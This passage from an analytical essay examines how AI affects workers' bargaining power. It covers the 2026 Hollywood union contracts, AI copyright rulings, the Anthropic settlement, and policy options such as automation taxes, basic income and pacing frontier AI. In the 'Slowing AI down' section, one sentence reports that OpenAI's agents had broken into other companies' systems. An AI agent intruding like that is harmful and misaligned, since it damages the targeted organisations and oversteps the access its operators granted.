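The best evidence for her prediction is how little work there was by 2026. US film and television had lost nearly a third of its jobs in four years. By the WGA's count, TV writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, although the strike took up part of it. Ray (2026), in *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*, calls the slump historic. A studio making fewer shows loses less from a strike, and members who have been out of work for months can't easily afford one.

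The slump also weakened the writers' health fund, because fewer people were working and paying into it. In its *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, WGA East says the negotiators accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three to get the contributions they needed to save the fund. Members will pay higher premiums, and from July 2027 they must earn $53,773 a year to qualify for coverage, up from $46,759. But the slump had causes besides AI, so even if the unions lost leverage, AI may not be the main reason.

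Pay rises were smaller too. Most of the writers' minimum rates rose by 5% in the first year of the 2023 contract but only 1.5% in the first year of the new one. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because the companies also agreed to raise their health contributions by about 3% of pay, bringing the combined increase to about 4.5%. The WGA says the companies will put an extra $280 million into the health fund over four years.

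The length of the contract is evidence, though not proof, against Bateman. The studios proposed four years, and the actors agreed only after the employers "made it worthwhile", according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). If the studios had expected actors to be powerless by 2029, they would have had a reason to prefer a short contract and get better terms in the next one. That they paid for an extra year without a strike suggests they still feared one. They may also have wanted to settle the AI rules before changes in the technology led the union to make new demands.

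The actors' vote is harder to interpret. *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that 91.42% voted yes in 2026, but on a turnout of only about 19%. In 2023, 78% voted yes on a turnout of about 38%. The share of all eligible members who voted yes fell from about 30% to 17%, and the share who voted no fell from about 8% to less than 2%. Members who didn't vote may have been content with the deal, resigned to it or aware that it would pass.

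Bateman had campaigned against the 2023 deal, saying actors should approve it only "if they don't want to work anymore" (TheWrap's *Justine Bateman Slams SAG-AFTRA Deal’s AI Provisions*), so she might regard the 2026 terms as improvements to a contract that was already too weak. But her prediction about leverage can be judged separately. The unions kept their 2023 protections and added to them, which would have been difficult if the studios no longer needed their members. They did not win a payment for training or a fixed price for replacing an actor.

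We would need to know what each side expected from a strike to judge the settlement better. A quiet settlement would look more like union weakness if studios had enough finished shows and AI tools to keep releasing new material for a year, and more like strength if they had expected to run short within weeks. A strike vote with high turnout would have shown whether members were willing to walk out. Over the next few years, the unions' record in arbitration will show whether the new clauses change what producers do.

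### Workers with less control

Video game actors, who also belong to SAG-AFTRA, needed a much longer strike to win AI terms. It began in July 2024 and lasted almost 11 months. One of their demands was that protections cover new AI uses of old recordings (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Members ratified a contract in July 2025, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* describes its treatment of AI as the notable change. The contract requires consent for replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. But many games don't use union actors, so a developer can avoid these rules more easily than a major film studio can avoid its own.

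The same union won some terms without a strike. Its agreement for TV animation requires notice and bargaining over any synthetic voice, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025). The 2023 film and television rule didn't apply to non-human characters, as Loeb & Loeb (2023) pointed out, and those could be most of the characters in a cartoon. In 2025, members voted 96.90% to 3.10% to approve a contract for commercials with rules on consent and pay for AI, according to SAG-AFTRA.

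Freelance illustrators and translators have professional associations that can survey members, publish model contracts and lobby. These associations can't halt a client's work, because the client can hire someone outside the association or use AI. In the United States, self-employed people who jointly set a minimum fee may also break antitrust law. Each freelancer therefore has to refuse bad terms alone.

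Most American office workers are in a similar position, since only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. Meta employees won concessions without one by petitioning against software that recorded their work, but a petition doesn't create a rule that an arbitrator can enforce. Unions also have difficulty protecting people whom employers never hire, such as young people looking for a first job, even when a contract prevents layoffs. The missing hires account for most of the gap in AI-exposed office jobs.

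The WGA's 2026 contract requires more cable and streaming series to employ two writers during production, in addition to the person running the show. Such a rule creates a place for a less experienced writer whether or not AI could do the work, but only if the studio makes the show.

### Agreements outside entertainment

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won the strongest recent agreement on automation. They went on strike for three days in October 2024, and the six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 raised pay by about 62%, kept a ban on fully automated equipment and tied some new technology to extra hiring. The contract is more about port machinery than AI, but it shows how much bargaining power workers can get from controlling a bottleneck. Translators have less of this power because a publisher can send a manuscript to a translator anywhere, while a shipping company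 can't easily send a full container ship to another port.

In 2023, hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas won contracts that require advance notice of new technology and pay workers who lose their jobs to it $2,000 for each year of service. The payment helps those workers and makes replacing them a little more expensive, but an employer that saves $40,000 a year by automating the job of someone with ten years' service would recover the $20,000 payment in six months.

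Notice clauses can matter even when they don't provide a payment. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news organisation Politico had broken its contract with its journalists' union by introducing AI tools without the notice and human oversight it had promised. This is a useful precedent for office workers because the union enforced limits on how an employer uses AI, although the contract did not prevent Politico from introducing it.

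### What the copyright cases decided

Creators without a union can still own work that AI companies need for training. In the United States, the main dispute is whether copying that work to train AI counts as fair use, a copyright exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, how different the new use is and whether it harms the market for the original.

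In February 2025 a federal judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied material from Thomson Reuters to build a legal research tool. The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because the tool was not generative AI and the two companies were direct competitors. Ross appealed, and in November 2025 WGA West joined a brief supporting Thomson Reuters.

In June 2025, two judges ruled on the use of books to train chatbots. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup held that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He compared authors' fear of competition from AI to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to the market for their books. But he thought training without permission would often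 be illegal, since AI could flood the market with competing works and reduce the incentive to write.

That disagreement matters more for displacement than the outcome of either case. Under Alsup's reasoning, an author has no legal complaint if she loses customers to a model trained on lawfully bought books, while under Chhabria's, that loss could help her win if she can prove it. The measured losses of copywriters and illustrators might then become useful in court, although each plaintiff would still have to connect the loss to the copying.

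The law was still unsettled in late October 2026, when WGA West and other creators' groups were filing briefs in support of *The New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. One brief came from unions of writers, actors, directors and musicians. This is a modest example of workers in several occupations supporting another party's case, though their own scripts, performances and music were also at stake.

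Visual artists have waited longest for a result. Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023. When Park and Tegmark wrote about the case later that year, the judge had said he was inclined to dismiss nearly all of it. He allowed the artists to revise their complaint, and in August 2024 he let their main copyright claims proceed. This improved the artists' position but did not settle whether the companies had infringed their copyright. The two sides were still gathering evidence in 2025, and clients could replace illustrators with AI throughout that time.

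European courts have also issued mixed rulings. Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's model because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain, and in November 2025 London's High Court rejected most of the rest of its case. A week later a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce. That ruling helps songwriters if a chatbot repeats their lyrics, but it doesn't help them much if the chatbot writes a new song.

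### Who gets paid

The largest settlement so far came from the part of the case that Anthropic lost. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 pirated books, or roughly $3,000 per book before legal fees. For many books, the author and publisher share the money. The authors had leverage because a trial could in theory have cost Anthropic about $72 billion, since courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. Even the usual minimum of $750 per work would have come to $360 million.

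Park and Tegmark describe an activist's struggle to find lawyers willing to help artists, and suggest that lawyers might join once AI threatens their own jobs. Lawyers in the Anthropic case had a simpler incentive, because they could earn a share of a very large payment.

The settlement covers only books that were on the list of pirated files and registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Writers whose work Anthropic had copied lawfully got nothing, and neither did translators and illustrators who had no rights in an eligible book. Screenwriters are often excluded from copyright payments because studios usually own the scripts, so in December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studios and asked them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. The new notice rule gives the guild a chance to ask for part of any licence fee, but the studio still decides whether to sell.

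The same division exists between record labels and musicians. In late 2025 Universal and Warner settled cases against AI music companies and agreed to license music to them. A label can earn money from a system that reduces demand for session musicians, and whether a musician gets a share depends on her contract.

Being paid for past copying gives writers no control over whether AI replaces them later. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not promise to stop training on books or to limit what customers do with its models. Under Alsup's ruling, it could buy a copy of a novel for perhaps $15, scan it and train on it without asking the author. Even if courts required a licence, one translator's refusal would hardly matter, because a developer could train on other people's translations. She would have much leverage only if most translators refused together, or if a court treated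 the flood of competing AI translations as a harm the developer had to pay for.

Another copyright rule may protect writers more. US law gives no copyright to material that a machine produced without a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision a year later. LAist's *Why Justine Bateman Worries That With AI 'Basically Everyone Will Be Replaced'* reports that the studios mentioned this problem during the 2023 talks. A studio that wants to stop others from copying its script therefore has a reason to hire a writer, though it may need only one where it used to hire five.

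### What the successful groups had in common

Acting early helped the writers, who won their rule on AI drafts before studios had come to rely on such drafts, so the studios gave up little by agreeing. But the artists who sued Stability AI acted several months earlier and gained far less. Unlike the writers, they could not stop production while they waited for an answer.

Workers' control over who does the work seems to have mattered more than timing. Major studios have agreed to use union writers and actors, and East Coast ports can't easily hire other dockworkers during a strike. Video-game actors have less control and had to strike for longer. Freelancers have almost none, and clients have been able to cut their fees one person at a time.

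The writers and actors also had each other's support. They were on strike together for more than two months in 2023, and Park and Tegmark think the writers' deal helped the actors get theirs. But both groups had the same employers, and each had its own demands, so their alliance is weak evidence that an accountant would make sacrifices for an illustrator, which is the kind of solidarity that is missing according to the divide-and-conquer argument.

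The book authors succeeded without striking or controlling who could enter their profession, because they had a legal right that Anthropic had violated on a huge scale. A right like this is valuable only if the other side must buy it or pay for violating it, so a right merely to discuss a training licence is much weaker.

These are only a few cases, and the winners had other advantages, including famous members and wealthy employers. Except for the limited staffing rules, none of them won a guaranteed amount of work. A studio can obey every AI clause in its contracts and still make half as many shows, or lose its audience to companies that never signed such contracts. Bateman warned of the second danger in 2023, predicting that AI video companies would "eat [the studios and streamers'] lunch".

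## Which policies would restore bargaining power

A policy can make displaced people better off without giving them any bargaining power. A monthly government payment helps a translator with no clients pay her rent, but it does not make anyone depend on her.

1. Which link in the argument does it act on?
2. Does it give people leverage, or only income? People have leverage if they can withhold something the other side needs, or stop it from doing something.
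3. Would it still work if employers no longer needed most people's labour?
4. Who could repeal it? If people lose political influence along with their work, a legislature could take back whatever it gave them.

| Policy | Link it acts on | What people get | If most labour is not needed | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Employers replace people | Some leverage, because AI costs more | Works only if the tax rises as AI gets cheaper | Legislature |
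| Basic income | None directly | Income, and time to turn down bad offers | Works if the state can fund it | Legislature |
| Shares or a public fund | Lost leverage becomes lost political influence | Income, plus leverage if owners can vote their shares | Works if AI companies stay profitable | Legislature, but taking shares from millions of owners is harder |
| Retraining | Bargaining power falls | Leverage, if employers need the new skills | Fails | Legislature |
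| Stronger unions | Bargaining power falls, and groups fail to unite | Leverage | Mostly fails | Legislature and courts |
| Notice and reporting | Groups fail to unite | Information | Gives no protection | Legislature |
| Limits on AI's pace | AI can do most paid work | Time | Delays that point | Governments, or developers if the limits are voluntary |

### A tax on each automated task

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, competing firms automate too much because each bears only part of the resulting loss in its industry's sales. Falk and Tsoukalas compared six remedies. The table applies them to the earlier example of five firms, using invented policy sizes.

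| Policy | Tasks automated | Best level for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Basic income of any size | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of their firm's profits | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining raises the share of lost wages that workers recover from 30% to 50% | 65% | 45% |
| Four of the five firms agree to hold back | 46% on average | 35% |
| Tax of 0.28 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

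Of these policies, only the tax on automated tasks brings firms to the level of automation that maximizes their combined profit. The tax per task equals the lost sales that fall on rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the industry's loss per automated task and N is the number of firms. With ℓ = 0.35 and five firms, the tax is 0.28. Each firm already loses 0.07 in sales for each task it automates, so the tax makes it bear the full 0.35. A tax on profits takes the same fraction at every level of automation, so it doesn't change which level is most profitable for a firm. Retraining narrows the gap between the level firms choose and the joint optimum, but mostly by raising the optimum.

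The tax would also help people bargain. In the earlier wage example, a worker whose fallback is 40 earns 50 when AI can do her job for 60. With a tax of 20 on using the AI, her employer would be willing to pay her up to 80, and her wage would rise to 60.

Firms might still oppose the tax. Without it, owners in the example gain 0.022 per task from AI. With the tax, they lose 0.037 if the government spends the revenue outside their industry, and they come out ahead only if they get back more than about 60% of that revenue. If AI produced 20% more per task than people, the tax would have to rise to about 0.49, because firms would also automate to take customers from one another.

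Compulsory severance pay could do much the same as a tax, which Falk and Tsoukalas claim is the only policy that works. If every firm had to pay a displaced worker 0.31 per automated task, automation in the example would also fall to 35%, and the money would go to that worker. They count severance as a partial remedy because it costs owners money and so lowers the level of automation that suits them best. In practice, severance has a different weakness, which is that an employer that automates by not hiring beginners owes no severance.

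### The taxes now on offer

Senate Democrats proposed a robot tax in Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025). The most developed bill in the House is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in August 2026. It would tax large AI companies on the tokens they sell (the small units of text that models process) or on their AI revenue, whichever tax is higher. The rates would start at 2% and 3% and rise with unemployment above 5%, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care. Two large public-sector unions support the bill, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

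At these rates the tax would hardly slow automation. In the five-firm example, AI costs 0.3 per task, so a 3% tax adds at most 0.009, and automation falls from 63% to 62%. Adding 0.28 per task would require a tax rate of about 93%. The public jobs could do more for bargaining power than the tax itself, because a decent public job gives workers a better fallback. But the tax rate depends on unemployment, which can stay low while pay and the hiring of young people fall.

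A tax on robots can replace lost tax revenue without saving jobs, as a hotel example in Fortune (2026) shows. A robot that costs $2 an hour replaces a housekeeper who earns $28. US payroll taxes on her wage come to about $4.30 an hour. If the hotel paid that amount on the robot instead, the government would lose no payroll tax, but the robot would still cost only $6.30 an hour and the housekeeper would still lose her job.

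Critics say taxing AI punishes progress. An article in *Reason* (2025) points out that nobody taxed the Model T or the cotton gin, and predicts slower innovation and less competitive companies. Supporters reply that the tax system already favours machines. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and that the law taxes capital more lightly. Removing that advantage seems easy to justify, even for someone who rejects the Layoff Trap argument. Taxing AI more heavily than labour would prevent some useful automation, and the case for it depends on displaced workers not finding equally good jobs. If they found better-paid ones, the best policy in the Layoff Trap model would be to subsidise automation.

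Automated tasks are also hard to define. If a translator uses AI for her first drafts and takes on twice as many commissions, it is hard to say how many tasks AI has taken from people. Casar's bill mostly avoids this question by taxing AI sales, but it therefore taxes AI that helps workers at the same rate as AI that replaces them. The bill can't avoid the question for open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, because the company using the model would pay only if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports similar vagueness in other proposals, though OpenAI has itself suggested that governments explore taxes related to automated labour.

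Firms could also move the work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a border charge like the ones some governments levy on carbon. A border charge would be harder to apply to a translation sent by email than to steel. Tracy Gordon and Elena Spatoulas of the Tax Policy Center would rather tax capital income more heavily, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. That avoids having to define AI and could raise a lot of money, but in the Layoff Trap model it would not change how much firms automate.

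### Basic income

Alex Bores, a New York State legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April 2026 that would tax AI companies and make direct payments once AI had displaced a meaningful amount of human labour (Wang, 2026, *NY Lawmaker Proposes AI Dividend Tax to Fund Direct Payments to Americans*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he mentions a universal basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains.

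A basic income leaves the incentive to automate unchanged because people get it whether or not they have a job. In the Layoff Trap example, a worker earns 1 while employed and recovers 0.3 after losing her job. If the government gives everyone 0.2, she has 1.2 with the job and 0.5 without it. The difference is still 0.7, so automating her task reduces the industry's sales by as much as before. If the extra income attracts new firms to the industry, over-automation gets slightly worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

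In the simple wage formula, an unconditional payment also leaves a worker's wage unchanged, because it doesn't change what she gains by accepting a job. But the formula ignores the pressure of running out of money. Someone who can pay next month's rent can turn down a bad offer or stay on strike longer, so a basic income would probably give people some leverage while employers still needed them. Once employers no longer needed them, it would keep them out of poverty, which is reason enough to want it even if it restores no bargaining power.

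Unemployment benefits improve a worker's fallback more directly, because she gets them only while she is out of work. In October Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would double their duration to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Unemployment benefits would not help a graduate who has never been hired, since people generally qualify through previous work.

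The main weakness of a basic income is that its recipients depend on whoever pays it. Bores calls his plan an insurance policy, but a policyholder needs some way to make the insurer pay. The best reply is that if almost everyone receives a payment, many people will defend it, as they did with Social Security. That would protect it as long as governments still had to win elections.

### Owning part of the AI companies

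Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to the federal government. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in AI-related receipts, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*. Sanders argues that the public should share the wealth because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge.

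Of the proposals here, public ownership depends least on people having jobs. But it would give the government a financial interest in AI companies' profits, including those they make by replacing workers. A government that relies on AI income is the danger described in the intelligence curse argument. Giving the shares to citizens instead would reduce that danger. Amodei suggests universal capital accounts, which would give each person their own investments. The shares would need voting rights to give people any leverage.

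Shares in AI companies may not be worth much if competition keeps profits low, so a fund that owned part of every large company would be safer.

Firms are unlikely to share their profits with workers unless the law requires it. In the five-firm example, a firm that gives its workers an extra dollar gets only 10 cents back in sales, because the workers spend 50 cents on the industry's products and 40 cents of that goes to rival firms.

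### Training and notice

Retraining is popular partly because it requires little of anyone. Osmonbekov reports that a bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler would give companies a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. A company would need to spend about $8,300 on an employee in a year to get the full credit.

AI may learn the new skills before workers do, and "prompt engineering", which the bill covers, is an obvious candidate. Retraining has worked when the economy needed people elsewhere, and it could work again for people who move into skilled trades or care. But because this credit goes to employers, it doesn't help the young people they don't hire.

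Two other bills would give the government better data on AI-related layoffs. One, which Sara Jacobs co-introduced, would make large employers and federal agencies report these layoffs to the Department of Labor. The other, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, comes from two senators from each party and would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. Employers can misstate AI's role, so both bills would work better if employers had to identify the tasks AI has taken over and report hiring as well as layoffs.

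Neither bill gives workers anything to bargain with. But in Golin and Rauh's experiment, people who learned that their jobs were at greater risk than they had thought became more willing to join a union. Reports by occupation could show an accountant what is happening to other accountants, which a general warning about AI does not. The reports would be cheap and worth having even if the disempowerment argument is wrong.

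### Stronger unions

In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main US union federation, called for laws that strengthen collective bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and recommends bills like the PRO Act. That bill would make it easier to form unions and let them strike in support of workers at other companies, which US law has largely banned since 1947. Legalizing these strikes is the only proposal here that directly helps people who still have leverage use it for people who have lost theirs.

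Higher union pay can give employers more reason to automate. Unions can respond by bargaining over how employers use AI as well as over wages, as Hollywood writers and actors did. Falk and Tsoukalas write that collective bargaining can't solve over-automation, but their argument is about voluntary agreements among firms, which each firm gains by breaking. A contract covering a whole industry could impose the same severance terms on every employer, and a union could enforce it. This would be difficult in the United States, where most bargaining takes place company by company.

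Unions lose most of their power once employers can manage without their members. A legal right to approve or refuse certain uses of AI would last longer because it doesn't depend on the threat of a strike, though the legislature could still repeal it.

### Slowing AI down

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

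In November, Amodei went further and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would let the government block risky training and have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, but opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports little enthusiasm for the plan outside Anthropic. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf noted in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). According to *Anthropic's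 AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), Sacks had also complained that an earlier Anthropic bill set its threshold so low that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups.

These objections apply to some parts of the plan more than others. Testing requirements cost small companies proportionally more, so they could protect the leading ones. A compulsory wait mainly holds back the company with the strongest model, which would often be Anthropic. Karpf objects to companies policing themselves, which supports giving the decision to a public body but does not show that the pace should stay as it is.

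AI companies can't easily slow development alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI and others may need to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. He was talking about security after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the other pacing proposals are also mainly about safety. These proposals would protect jobs only indirectly, because employers could keep replacing people with the models they already have.

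Slower progress would give unions time to organise and displaced people time to find other work. But it might not make anyone more willing to unite. In the five-group voting example, the votes come out the same whether they are one year apart or five. Delay can even weaken solidarity, because people who would lose their work later have longer to feel safe. The lawyer in the earlier example from Park and Tegmark's model expects to keep her work for three more years. If slower progress doubles that to six, she needs a larger yearly benefit before she will support unity. If she is patient, that benefit rises only from 0.28 to 0.32 times the cost, but if she is very impatient, it rises from about 160 to more than 3,000 times the cost.

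A slowdown that only lengthens the stages of automation could leave each group of workers as isolated as before. Governments would help more by using the time to pass protections for all occupations, including those AI has not yet reached. Lawyers would then not have to make a sacrifice for translators, because the same law would protect both.

### What legislators discuss

When legislators discuss AI and work, they mostly talk about how to speed up AI adoption. *Meeting the Coming Wave* covers 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026, and 5,317 of those speeches dealt with AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg used an AI model to classify the responses that speakers proposed, and checked a sample against human judgments.

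| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investment and help with adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, including basic income | 2.3% |

Even the regulation category is only partly about jobs. Copyright and protection for creative work and the media made up 36% of it. Safeguards against displacement made up 27%, or about 6% of all responses. Training came up at similar rates across party families. The radical left was the only family that mainly favoured restriction, while greens were evenly split and social democrats leaned towards adoption. Radical-right parties sounded much like mainstream conservatives, although earlier research found that workers at risk of automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

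The data cover speeches, not laws, and end before the American tax bills of summer and autumn 2026. Visible job losses could also quickly change what politicians talk about. Still, the figures suggest that policies to preserve bargaining power had few advocates in parliament while AI was spreading.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical AI regulations. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety ahead of innovation. For AI at work, though, they had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by companies. Support for regulating AI did not differ significantly by occupation, so people in different lines of work may agree on more than the divide-and-conquer argument suggests. But the survey did not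 test whether people would give something up for workers in another trade.
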